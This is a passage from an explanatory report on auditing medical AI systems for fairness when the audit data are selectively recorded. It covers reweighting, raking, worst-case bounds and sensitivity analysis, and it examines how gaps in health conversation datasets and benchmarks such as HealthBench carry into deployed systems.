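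*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an algorithm for diabetic eye disease that had a sensitivity of 87% when its developers validated it but only 60% to 80% in public health settings in northern India, partly because of cameras that produced poorer images. Controlling for image quality would help the developer find the fault, but the result would leave out much of what patients at those clinics experienced.

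Severity raises the same difficulty when one group comes to hospital later in the course of a disease, as Chiang and colleagues estimated that Black patients with heart failure do. Matching patients on severity shows whether a system works equally well for both groups when their disease is equally advanced. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted gap measures the harm caused by the delay.

Adjustment can also create a false gap through Berkson's bias. If doctors refer group B's patients to specialists only when they are very ill, controlling for the type of clinic means comparing sicker patients from group B with healthier ones from group A. Ferracane and Konam also risked this bias when they left some specialists' visits out of the conversation audit.

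Adjusting for a variable is easiest to justify when unequal treatment is unlikely to have caused it. Age comes closest to meeting this condition, but the ages of a hospital's patients still depend partly on who falls ill early and who can get an appointment. Adjusting is hardest to justify for insurance, clinic, equipment and severity at the first visit, because all of these can result from unequal access.

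Pfohl and colleagues recommend using controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary comparison of groups. Auditors should report the gap both with and without adjustment, at least when adjustment changes the result noticeably and the control variable might reflect unequal access. They should also show how that variable is distributed in each group, so that readers can see what the adjustment removed. If they control for several variables, adding them one at a time helps, although the share of the gap that each seems to explain can depend on the order in which they are added.

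When a developer compares two versions of a model on the same patients, the unadjusted gaps are often enough, because the case mix is the same for both. A health service deciding whether to buy a system usually needs both the adjusted and unadjusted gaps. In the clinic example, an adjusted gap of zero means retraining the model to treat the groups alike would achieve little, but the ten-point unadjusted gap is a reason for the service to improve the equipment at the clinics group B uses.

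## Correcting or bounding the result with population data

When selection may have distorted a measured gap, auditors can sometimes use outside information, such as a census, a health survey or a disease registry, to estimate the true gap. The methods differ mainly in how much auditors must know about the people missing from their data. Reweighting needs the most information and gives a single corrected score. A worst-case bound needs only the number of missing cases, but its range is often too wide to be useful.

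### Reweighting to known population shares

Reweighting means counting some records more and others less so that the sample matches the target population on chosen variables. The basic formula is

weight = share of the population / share of the data

In the example of mild and severe illness, mild cases were half of all group B's cases but only a fifth of its recorded ones, so the group's measured sensitivity was 0.74 when its true sensitivity was 0.65. If a registry gives the true mix, each mild case is weighted by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and each severe case by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

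| Group B | Mild | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Weight | 2.5 | 0.625 | – |
| Weighted cases | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Weighted cases that the system finds | 125 | 200 | 325 |

The weighted score is 325/500 = 0.65, which is correct.

The correction makes the score less precise, because half of it now depends on only 100 mild cases. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

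(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 500² / (100 × 2.5² + 400 × 0.625²) = 320

Every 100 recorded cases therefore give about as much precision as 64 cases from a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows from about four percentage points to five. The design effect is the ratio of the actual to the effective sample size, here 500/320 = 1.56.

These weights use the mix of severity among ill people, which a census doesn't record. Auditors can weight by census figures for age or income instead, but only if ill people are as likely to appear in the data as healthy people of the same age and income. If auditors are estimating only sensitivity, ill people can be over-represented, as long as it is by the same factor in every age and income bracket.

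Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. Each record's weight is one divided by its chance of being included in the data. Mild cases in group B had a 20% chance, so each recorded one gets a weight of 5 and stands for itself and four others. Severe cases had an 80% chance and get a weight of 1.25. The score is (50 × 5 + 320 × 1.25) / (100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25) = 650/1,000 = 0.65. The two methods agree because the score depends only on the ratio of the weights, and both methods count a mild case four times as much as a severe one.

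Auditors rarely know each person's chance of being included in a dataset, so they have to estimate it. Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, did this for All of Us, an American research programme whose participants are volunteers. They pooled 310,533 participants with 16,639 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which chooses people at random. They then fitted a model to predict which source a person came from, using ten variables that included age, education, insurance and smoking. Each participant's weight is (1 − P) / P, where P is the predicted probability that the person came from All of Us. Finally, they adjusted the weights so that the weighted totals matched census counts by age, sex and race.

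The weights brought all ten variables closer to the national figures. They also brought the associations between pairs of variables closer to those in the survey, raising R² from 0.74 to 0.96. But these checks used the same ten variables as the weights, so they are weak evidence that anything else about the cohort became more accurate. The survey is also incomplete, because only 34.6% of the people selected for its 2021–2023 round gave an interview and 25.7% had the medical examination.

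### Raking

Sometimes auditors know the population's totals for each variable but not for combinations, such as the number of older people in rural areas. They can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the totals for one variable at a time. For example, 100 recorded patients might include 20 people under 65 (10 in cities and 10 in rural areas) and 80 older people (60 in cities and 20 in rural areas), while the population is half under 65 and half rural.

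1. Multiply the younger patients' weights by 50/20 = 2.5 and the older patients' by 50/80 = 0.625. Age now matches, but 62.5% of the weighted sample lives in cities.
2. Multiply city patients' weights by 50/62.5 = 0.8 and rural patients' by 50/37.5 = 1.33. Place now matches, but 53.3% of the weighted sample is under 65.
3. Adjust for age again, which leaves 50.9% in cities.
4. Repeat until both variables match closely enough.

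Raking doesn't correct the association between the variables. In these data, older patients have three times the odds of living in a city that younger patients have, both before and after raking. If selection produced that association, the weighted number of older rural patients will be wrong.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Weighting the United States All of Us Research Program data*, used raking to weight 100,391 All of Us participants to match the National Health Interview Survey on age, sex, race and ethnicity, region, income and home ownership. They included the variables in the first two rows below in the raking, but not the others.

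| | National survey | All of Us, unweighted | All of Us, raked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 51.6% | 65.6% | 51.6% |
| Aged 65 or over | 21.7% | 31.8% | 21.7% |
| College graduate | 29.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Saw a doctor in the past year | 83.3% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Has hypertension | 31.2% | 32.2% | 29.2% |

Raking hardly changed the share of college graduates, which was still more than twice the national figure. It made the estimate for hypertension worse, probably because the excess of older participants had been offsetting too low a rate of hypertension at any given age. Across six health measures, the average error fell only from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

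The row on doctor's visits matters most for an audit of recorded conversations. Nationally, 16.7% of adults had not seen a doctor in the past year, compared with 7.2% of the raked sample. So a dataset can match the country on age, sex, race and income and still contain too few people who rarely see a doctor.

Developers also use "reweighting" for a training method with a different purpose. Its weights make the outcome look equally common in every group, whatever its true prevalence. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a minority group in which the outcome was more common. Training with these weights raised the share of that group's cases that the model missed by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness came from this increase in missed cases.

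### When weights can't correct the score

Weights correct the score only if they use the variables related both to who is in the data and to how well the system works. In a simulation in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021), people whose outcomes were harder to predict were also less likely to be in the source data, so a model's mean squared error was 0.47 in the source data but 0.74 in the target population.

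Severity plays this role in group B. Suppose the hospital records age but not severity, half of the group's cases are in patients under 65, and 60% of those cases are mild, compared with 40% of the cases in older patients.

| Group B | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded cases | 220 | 280 |
| Recorded cases that the system finds | 158 | 212 |
| Measured sensitivity | 0.718 | 0.757 |

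Weighting the two age groups equally lowers the score only from 0.740 to 0.738, while the true score is 0.65. Nearly all of the error remains, although the weighted sample's exact match on age may reassure readers.

The variable must also appear in both the audit data and the population data. *To weight or not to weight?*, a study of three collections of health data, left disability out of its weights for All of Us because about 61% of the values were missing. It left out gender identity because the national survey had no question about it.

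Weighting also requires common support, meaning every kind of person in the target population appears at least sometimes in the data. If no mild cases in group B reached the data, the measured sensitivity would be 0.80, and no weights could change it. If one mild case did, that person would stand for half of the group, and the corrected sensitivity would be 0.90 or 0.40 depending on whether the system found that case. Auditors can cap extreme weights, but this brings back some of the bias.

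As Wang and colleagues point out, All of Us doesn't enrol people who are in prison, and the National Health Interview Survey doesn't interview them. Weighting one to the other therefore can't produce results for prisoners. Similarly, records of medical visits leave out people who never see a doctor. An auditor could give more weight to patients who come once in five years to represent them, but would have to assume that the system works equally well for both groups.

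### Using population records without outcomes

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues developed a correction for auditors who have two datasets. One contains true outcomes but has selection bias. The other, a representative sample of the population, records the same features and each person's group but not the outcomes. Auditors don't need to know which variable caused the selection.

The method assumes that ill people fall into subtypes and healthy people into others. It also assumes that each subtype has the same distribution of features in both datasets and in every group, and that only its share differs. Mild and severe illness in group B fit this description, because selection changed their shares from 50% each to 20% and 80% but didn't change the distribution of features within either. The subtypes don't have to be labelled in the data, because the method infers them from the features. It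 assumes that each subtype has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so the whole population is a mixture of these distributions.

The correction has five steps:

1. Fit bell curves to the labelled ill people and to the labelled healthy people.
2. For each person in the population sample, calculate the probability of belonging to each subtype.
3. Use those probabilities to update the curves and the share of each subtype in each group. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
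4. Give each labelled ill person a weight based on their features, x: weight = p(x | ill, group, population) / p(x | ill, group, labelled data).
5. Calculate sensitivity as the weighted share of ill people whom the system flags. Do the same with healthy people for the false positive rate, and combine both with the estimated prevalence to get positive predictive value.

If the features revealed severity perfectly, step 4 would give group B's mild cases a weight of 2.5 and its severe cases 0.625, as before. If mild cases look much like healthy people, many different mixtures will fit the population data about equally well, so the weights will be less reliable.

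A second version of the method weights all the labelled ill people to resemble each group in turn, so it works even when the labelled data don't record anyone's group.

Under the strongest selection in the researchers' simulations, uncorrected gaps were off by 25 to 40 percentage points. Errors in the corrected gaps were much smaller and grew only slightly as selection became stronger. The version that uses each group's own records did less well when a minority group had only about 125 labelled records. In that setting, an older method that ignores selection was slightly more accurate for two of the three metrics.

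These simulations favoured the method because De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues generated the data from bell curves with shared subtypes and gave the method the correct number of subtypes. Real patients may not fit that pattern. The method also fails, for lack of common support, if a disease has a subtype that is absent from the labelled data, which might happen in practice.

The researchers also applied the correction to MutPred2, software that predicts whether a small genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from ClinVar, a public database that draws mainly on patients and often omits their ancestry. The population sample was 851,704 variants from gnomAD, a database that draws on the general population. The researchers compared variants found only in Europeans (excluding Finns) with those found only in one of four other populations, using three metrics and three thresholds.

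All 36 gaps were below 2.1 percentage points, although 15 were statistically significant. The largest gap in sensitivity was between European variants (56.6%) and African or African American ones (55.5%). The largest gap in positive predictive value was between European variants (84.0%) and Middle Eastern ones (82.0%). De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues concluded that the evidence of unfairness was minimal.

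That conclusion is plausible, but nobody knows the true gaps, so the case study can't show that the correction worked. It also treats gnomAD as representative and covers only variants found in a single population, which were 58.4% of those with ancestry information. The unit of analysis is a variant, so the result doesn't show how often patients from each population get a wrong answer.

Hospitals could use this method when they have records for all their patients but true outcomes only for the patients doctors tested. It is much less suited to people who never came to the hospital, because no one has their features either. A conversation audit would need a population sample that includes the words spoken in unrecorded visits.

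### Limiting the error with partial population data

Liu and colleagues start from less information. Their method gives an upper limit on a model's average error, or loss, in the target population. Auditors need:

- the model and the selected data, including outcomes;
- the population's full distribution for at least one variable that affects selection, such as income;
- the population's mean and variance for every other variable that might affect selection.

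They don't need outcomes from the population. Write Ũ for the selection variables whose population distribution they know and U* for the rest. The upper limit is

average over the selected data of [w × φ × loss]

where

w = p(Ũ) / p(Ũ | S=1)

φ = max over u* of p(X, Y | u*, Ũ, S=1) / p(X, Y | Ũ, S=1)

The first factor, w, is an ordinary weight that corrects for the known variables. The second, φ, allows for the worst-case effect of the remaining variables. Suppose auditors know the population's incomes and its overall rate of disability, but not how many people in each income bracket are disabled. In one bracket, smokers with heart disease are 10% of the recorded patients but 15% of the disabled ones. In the worst case, everyone in that bracket is disabled, so φ is 15/10 = 1.5.

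The method makes this worst-case assumption separately for each kind of patient. For example, if smokers were most common among disabled people and non-smokers among everyone else, the method would give extra weight to both smokers and non-smokers, even though the two worst cases can't both be true. The limit is therefore usually higher than the true error.

Auditors may not know which variables belong in U*. Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the selected data match the population's means or variances, and keep the variables that those weights clearly depend on. They also assume that people with the same values of all the selection variables are alike whether or not they reached the data, and that there is common support. They offer three checks on these assumptions:

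- Compare the distribution of estimated inclusion probabilities in the selected data and the population. Little overlap suggests a lack of common support.
- Calculate the design effect of the weights. A cautious user might distrust weights with a design effect far above 10.
- Check whether patients with the same selection variables look alike when their estimated chances of inclusion differ.

None of these checks can detect a selection variable that is missing from the data altogether.

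Liu and colleagues tested the method by simulating selection within All of Us, where they knew the true loss. Their measure was log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. (A model that gave everyone a 50% risk would score 0.69.)

| Method | True loss was at or below the estimate | Average difference from the true loss | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 97% | 0.06 too high | 26.3 |
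| Simple weighting on the known variables | 82% | 0.01 too low | 11.8 |
| Raking | 79% | 0.01 too low | 4.6 |

The 97% is good evidence that the bound usually holds in these tasks, but the comparison with 82% is a little unfair to simple weighting. Weighting is meant to estimate the loss, so even a good estimate should sometimes fall below the true value. On average, the weighted estimate was closer to the true loss than the bound was. The bound is the better choice when underestimating the loss would be dangerous, and weighting is better when auditors want the most likely value. The bound's design effect was also well above the level a cautious user would accept.

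When the selected data came from the hospital dataset MIMIC-IV and the target population was All of Us, the bound was close to the true loss for predicting hypertension and type 2 diabetes. The true loss for predicting deaths in hospital was unknown, so the researchers could only argue that the predicted decline in performance was consistent with earlier studies.

The method bounds overall loss, not the gap between groups, and Liu and colleagues leave bounds for subgroups to future work. To bound the gap, an auditor would need a lower and an upper bound on each group's loss. Even fairly tight bounds may not show which group has the higher loss. If group A's loss were between 0.30 and 0.40 and group B's between 0.35 and 0.50, group B's loss could be anywhere from 0.05 lower than group A's to 0.20 higher.

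The choice of All of Us as the target population also needs care. Liu and colleagues call it nationally representative, but *Access to oral health care and its social determinants across the lifespan* notes that the programme doesn't use a sampling method designed to represent the nation. Even so, *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage*, a 2025 study, found that almost every group that medical research had neglected made up at least as large a share of the programme as of the census. But Kambara and colleagues found that the volunteers were older, more often female, better educated and more likely to have insurance than Americans in general.

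How closely a cohort matches the national population also depends on which participants researchers keep. Kambara and colleagues found the cohort less White than the country. Wang and colleagues used a smaller sample, limited to people with complete survey answers, that was 78% White, compared with 64% nationally. Liu and colleagues kept 255,612 of 628,664 participants after removing those with no linked medical records or physical measurements, along with some others. Everyone in their target population had therefore had some contact with the health system. Their results support using the method to generalize from one hospital to a broader group of patients, but not to people who seldom or never see a doctor.

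### The worst case

Auditors who know only how many cases are missing can still calculate a range. Let q be the share of a group's cases that reached the data, m the measured sensitivity and u the unknown sensitivity among the missing cases. Then

true sensitivity = q × m + (1 − q) × u

Since u must be between 0 and 1, the true value is between q × m and q × m + (1 − q). Half of group B's cases were recorded, with a measured sensitivity of 0.74, so the true sensitivity is between 0.37 and 0.87. This range holds whatever the reason people are missing, although sampling error widens it slightly and auditors still need a good estimate of q. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) traces this approach, partial identification, to the economist Charles Manski.

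In group A, 80% of cases were recorded, and the sensitivity among them was 0.75, so the true sensitivity for the whole group is between 0.60 and 0.80. The gap in sensitivity between the groups could therefore be anywhere from 27 points in group B's favour to 43 points in group A's. This range includes the true gap of ten points, but it doesn't show which group the system serves worse.

Each group's range is as wide as its share of missing cases, so the method works well when few are missing. If 95% of cases in both groups were recorded, with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.75, the true gap would be between 9 and 19 points, and selection alone couldn't account for it. Audits of recorded conversations miss most cases. If only 12% of one group's ill people and 4.5% of another's reach the data, the ranges cover 88 and 95.5 points, which is too wide to be useful.

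A further assumption can narrow the range. If auditors assume the system works no better for missing cases than for recorded ones, group B's sensitivity can't exceed 0.74. If they assume it finds between 40% and 80% of missing cases, the range becomes 0.57 to 0.77. They need a reason for such assumptions, because missing cases aren't always harder to detect.

Auditors can calculate similar ranges even when the audit data don't record anyone's group. Suppose that 60% of the cases in a neighbourhood belong to group B and the system finds 70% of all cases there. Its sensitivity for group B could be anywhere from 50% (if it found every case in the other groups) to 100%. In a neighbourhood where 95% of cases belong to group B, the range is only 68% to 74%. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) develops general methods for calculating such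 ranges by combining a dataset that records outcomes with another that records people's groups. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) tested a related approach and found that the ranges consistently contained the true values, though it used few variables and only one type of fairness measure.

### How strong would the selection have to be?

Sensitivity analysis (unrelated to a test's sensitivity) shows how a result changes as an assumption becomes less true. It can give a more useful answer than the worst case, which may assume implausibly strong selection.

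For a gap in sensitivity, one number is enough for each group. Let k be the chance that a case the system would find reaches the data, divided by the same chance for a case it would miss. Then

true odds of detection = measured odds of detection / k

Group B's measured odds are 0.74/0.26 = 2.85. The next table keeps group A's score at 0.75.

| k in group B | Group B's true sensitivity | True gap |
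|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 10 points in group B's favour |
| 1 (no bias) | 0.74 | 1 point |
| 1.25 | 0.69 | 6 points |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 10 points |
| 2 | 0.59 | 16 points |

Selection can hide a ten-point gap even when cases the system would detect are only one and a half times as likely to reach the data as cases it would miss.

Auditors can use the variables they have recorded to judge which values are plausible. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* makes such a comparison informally. If well-insured patients are twice as likely to be recorded as uninsured ones, an unrecorded variable might have an effect of similar size. The comparison is only a guide, since the unrecorded variable could have a larger effect than any recorded one.

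Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, present a sensitivity analysis for cases where auditors have the target population's features but not its outcomes. The usual assumption is that people with the same features have the same risk in both places. Their model, called an exponential tilt, lets the odds of illness for these people in the target population be e^γ times the odds in the data. When γ is 0, the usual assumption holds. When γ is 0.69, the odds double, so if 2.5% of unflagged patients with certain features are ill in the data, 4.9% of such patients are ill in the target population.

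Auditors recalculate the score for several values of γ. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) explains that this kind of model gives a single answer for each value instead of a range. If auditors know how common the disease is in the population, they can choose the value of γ that reproduces that prevalence.

Fawkes and colleagues built a more general tool that can also handle several kinds of bias at once. The auditor first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect the outcome, the system's output and inclusion in the data. The auditor then chooses a number for the strength of the bias. For selection bias, this is the share of the population missing from the data. Software searches all the populations that fit the data, the graph and that number, and reports the smallest and largest possible values of the fairness metric. The auditor repeats the search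 with stronger bias to see when the range becomes uninformative.

Even small amounts of missing or wrong data can make a bound on unfairness uninformative. Fawkes and colleagues examined a model that predicted income from census data. When they allowed 5% of the population to be missing and 5% of the outcomes to be wrong, the largest possible violation of equalized odds reached the metric's maximum value.

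Missing data on as few as 5% of people can greatly widen the range of possible results, partly because some groups are small. In a population of 100,000, a group might have 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 are recorded as ill. If another 5,000 people are missing, in the worst case they could all be ill members of that group. If the measured sensitivity were 0.80, the true value could then be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.97. Auditors can rule out most of these scenarios if they know how many people are missing from each group, not just overall.

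Additional assumptions narrow the range but can mislead. Fawkes and colleagues show this with COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffended. When they assumed that errors in the recorded outcome were unrelated to the defendants' other characteristics, the range for one error rate shrank to a single value, however many outcomes were recorded wrongly. They recommend starting with few assumptions so that auditors can see which ones most affect the result.

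### Choosing between weights, bounds and new data

The choice between correcting and bounding the result depends partly on the decision the audit will inform. Suppose a health service will reject any system that misses at least five more cases per 100 in one group than in another. If the worst-case range for the gap is 9 to 19 points, the service can reject the system without further work. If the range is −27 to 43 points, the service needs better information.

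Reweighting is a reasonable next step if auditors know which factors affect selection into the data, have figures for those factors in both the data and the population, and find no very large weights. They should also report the unweighted score and use a sensitivity analysis to show how much an unrecorded variable could change the result. If they have to guess which factors affect selection, or if some kinds of people are missing from the data entirely, they should report a range or collect new data.

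Collecting more records from the same source would leave group B's score at about 0.74. A small random sample of the missing cases would improve the estimate far more. If auditors tested the system on 50 randomly chosen cases from group B's 500 unrecorded ones, they would expect it to find about 28 (56%). Their estimate for the whole group would be 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.65, with a margin of error of about seven points. This would narrow the possible range from 0.37–0.87 to about 0.58–0.72. With 200 cases, the margin would be four points.

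*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) describes how researchers can select some of the patients whose outcomes are missing from medical records and obtain those outcomes through telephone interviews, surveys or a closer reading of their charts. This is fairly cheap when the patients are already in the hospital's records, but it costs more when they have never been there, because auditors must first find out who is ill. If 10% of the people outside the records have the disease, auditors must test about 500 of them to find 50 cases.

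Some of the people selected will refuse or be unreachable, and they may be the ones the system serves worst. If only 30 of the 50 respond, the worst-case assumption still applies to the other 40% of the missing cases. The range for group B would then be 20 points wide, plus sampling error, instead of 50. Effort is therefore often better spent on persuading reluctant people to take part than on enlarging the sample.

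Auditors may also want extra people from small groups. *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* distinguishes between matching the population and recruiting similar numbers from each group, and proposes a way to divide recruitment resources between sites, which improved both in simulations. Recruiting similar numbers makes a fairness audit's scores for small groups more precise, and auditors can use weights to restore the population's proportions when they need an overall figure. But any new sites must reach people whom the old ones missed.

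For recorded conversations, a clinic could choose visits at random for a few weeks and ask the patients and clinicians for permission to record them, including the urgent or sensitive visits that clinicians usually leave out. This would show how well the system works across all the clinic's visits. To learn about people who never attend, auditors would have to find them through a household survey and offer them a consultation.

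## How the bias carries into benchmarks and deployed systems

Most auditors reuse existing data instead of recruiting the people who are missing from them, so the gaps in one dataset can affect many later evaluations. They can also affect the systems themselves, in four steps:

1. Researchers turn a dataset into a test set.
2. Developers use the test set to choose between models.
3. Hospitals and companies deploy the chosen model, often in places like those the data came from.
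4. The deployed system's logs become the next dataset.

There is evidence for parts of this cycle, but the idea that a bias travels all the way round it is an inference.

### From one dataset to the next

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) takes its test set from questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, with identifying details removed and the wording changed. Physicians then compared the answers of OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. The 620 questions come from real work and cover 30 specialties, but they exclude questions from doctors who don't use OpenEvidence and any that its users have learned not to ask it, which could bias the comparison in OpenEvidence's favor.

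Developers use such tests to guide their work. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists two of the company's own benchmarks, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, among the tests it uses to measure progress. But an overall score can be a poor guide to fairness. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021), Forde, Cooper and colleagues trained the same chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the random order of the images. For any one condition, the 50 versions' AUCs differed by at most 0.023, but the gap in sensitivity between men and women varied by up to 22.6 points. Some conditions may have had little more than 50 positive cases for each sex, so a larger test set would probably show less variation. Even so, a developer who picks the version with the best overall score leaves the gap largely to chance.

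Forde and colleagues didn't examine the effect of test sets that leave people out. An invented example shows how these omissions could change the choice of model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for people who often see a doctor | 90% | 85% |
| Sensitivity for people who seldom do | 60% | 80% |
| Score on a test set with 90% frequent attenders | 87% | 84.5% |
| Score in a population with 50% frequent attenders | 75% | 82.5% |

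The developer would choose model 1, although model 2 would find more cases in the population. It is unknown how often real developers make this kind of mistake.

There is weaker evidence that companies deploy models where their data came from. Richer and more urban American hospitals are more likely to have ambient scribes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI first offered the product only to verified clinicians in the United States. But Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* that developers mostly base the scribes used there on models built and tested on speech from richer countries. In that case, the test set may not even represent the people who use the product.

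Jaiswal and colleagues also interviewed staff at four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India. One organisation keeps doctors' corrections as feedback, and another stores both the original and the edited notes to improve its models, where customer agreements allow. OpenAI, however, says it won't train models on conversations from ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Corrections are also an unreliable record of errors, because doctors correct only what they notice. *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the University of California, San Francisco has no technical means of confirming that a doctor has read a note before signing it. Suppose a scribe makes ten errors per 100 notes in each of two groups. If doctors catch eight of them in group A but only four in group B, perhaps because they don't speak those patients' language,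 the logs will show half as many errors in group B.

A small disadvantage could grow with each round of the cycle. If group B supplies 20% of the records and its members are 0.9 times as likely as group A's to keep using each new version, group B's share of the records falls to 18% after one round and 13% after five. Developers can prevent this by recruiting the missing groups. One of the Indian organisations said it had collected medical conversations in more than 50 languages.

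### Where conversation data come from

Jaiswal and colleagues surveyed 13 datasets of conversations between patients and clinicians. Little of the material in them comes from real visits.

| Origin | Datasets | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 7 | 57 to about 3,900 items |
| Written online consultations | 4 | About 4,100 to 3.65 million |
| Recorded in a hospital | 1 | 162 recordings |
| Not stated | 1 | 6,600 |

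The hospital recordings of psychiatric consultations in India are the only set that isn't public. Companies hold much larger private collections, such as the one used in the 2020 conversation audit, but outside auditors can't normally use them.

The largest set is *MedDialog*, for which He, Chen and colleagues (2020) collected 257,454 English consultations from two websites and more than a million Chinese ones from a third. They write that the patients differ in nationality, age, gender, occupation, education and income, and that this diversity "greatly minimizes population biases".

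A diverse dataset can still have selection bias. Diversity means that many kinds of people appear in the data, but selection bias depends on how often they appear and whether they resemble the people who don't. A dataset in which 1% of patients are poor is still diverse, but a model's average score on it barely reflects how well the model works for poor patients. Diversity helps with common support, so auditors could in principle reweight the records, but He and colleagues give no counts by age, income or education.

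Online consultations, such as those in MedDialog, also select their users. Patients need internet access and must be able to describe their problem in writing, and people with emergencies are likely to go elsewhere. But these sites can also reach people whom clinics miss. In the example that He and colleagues print, a woman with chest pain writes that she can't see a doctor in person because of a lockdown. MedDialog therefore has different gaps from a set of recorded visits, but not necessarily more. It is a poor test for scribes because it contains no speech and its English consultations average just two messages, one from the patient and one from the doctor.

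*DocTalkBN* (Saha, Naznin and colleagues, 2026) uses another source of real speech, medical phone-in programmes on national television in Bangladesh. The dataset has 558 hours of audio in Bengali, a language with few such resources. Only 1,515 of its 11,789 dialogues (12.9%) are calls from patients, and in the rest a presenter questions a doctor. The callers are people who watch these programmes, get through and are willing to discuss their health on air. Saha and colleagues sorted the calls by the doctor's advice, and only 44 led to a recommendation of urgent care. If a tenth of the calls are set aside for testing, about four of them will be urgent, far too few to show whether a system recognises emergencies.

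### Indian consultations, real and artificial

Simulated conversations may not resemble real ones, even when they are in the right language. Jaiswal and colleagues compared two simulated English datasets, ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog, with simulated Hindi consultations from Eka Care, an Indian company that makes a scribe. They sampled 150 conversations from each dataset and used a language model to classify what was said.

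| | ACI-Bench | MTS-Dialog | Eka Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's words for each word from the patient | 2.06 | 1.95 | 0.89 |
| Clinician's turns that are directive | 20% | 18% | 62% |
| Patient's turns that agree without a further question | 18% | 21% | 64% |
| Turns with interruptions | About 0% | About 0% | 12% |

A scribe that does well on orderly English conversations could struggle with interruptions, or with relatives speaking for the patient, which is common in India. The comparison doesn't test this because it didn't include a scribe. All three datasets are also simulated, so some of the differences may reflect how their makers imagined a consultation.

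Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) went further in *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* by including real consultations. Patients participated more in the Indian consultations than in the American ones, but doctors kept tighter control. When language models wrote Indian consultations, they often drifted towards the American pattern. The artificial doctors explained and reassured too much, and the artificial patients answered with uniform confidence and stock thanks.

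Each of the four ways the researchers generated conversations had drawbacks. Basing a conversation on a real clinical note kept it closer to the case but removed colloquial speech and switching between languages. Using separate AI agents for the two speakers made the turn-taking more natural but the speech too wordy and too sympathetic. The two Indian studies share several researchers, so they aren't fully independent. Still, they give auditors good reason to compare artificial conversations with at least a few real ones before relying on the artificial ones.

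### What health chatbot benchmarks contain

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model wrote most of them from types of situation that physicians had listed. Others came from red teaming, in which physicians try to make a model fail, and from a list of common health searches on Google. The developers then filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency. HealthBench therefore mostly represents what physicians expect people to ask, and a situation that none of them thought of could be included only through the Google searches.

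HealthBench Professional tests how models answer clinicians rather than the public. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that it has 525 cases. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third came from red teaming. The Decoder reports that the hardest were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. This makes strong models easier to distinguish, but the score no longer describes ordinary use. If a fifth of the original pool were hard, and each hard conversation were 3.5 times as likely to be chosen as an easier one, hard conversations would make up 47% of the benchmark. A model that scored 40 on those and 70 on the rest would then score 56 on the benchmark but 64 on the pool. Reweighting could correct this difference, but the new score would still describe the doctors' original pool rather than the questions clinicians ask in practice.

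Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined 18,707 questions from HealthBench and five other public datasets. The researchers, who all work for Apple, used a language model to classify most of the questions. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 questions and judged 97% of the model's labels reasonable.

| | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US visits to doctors' offices |
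|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Questions about people over 65 made up 4.6% of the total, and questions about children 6.4%. Only 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those were medical forum posts rather than chatbot conversations.

These gaps are real, but the comparison with visits probably exaggerates some of them, because people don't ask a chatbot for the same things they see a doctor about. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied ChatGPT users in four countries and classed 12% to 16% of their health conversations as questions about a condition or its care. Its categories differ from Rajkomar and colleagues', but that share is much closer to 5.5% than 39% is. Many questions also don't reveal a person's age, so some of the "adults" in the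 benchmarks may be over 65.

The unit of analysis also affects the totals. The researchers split 857 invented cases, based on data from wearable devices, into 3,271 questions about sleep and fitness, which make up 17% of the questions in the six datasets. Counting each case once would raise the share of every other kind of question.

Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks contain too little evidence to tell whether chatbots give worse answers to older people or children.

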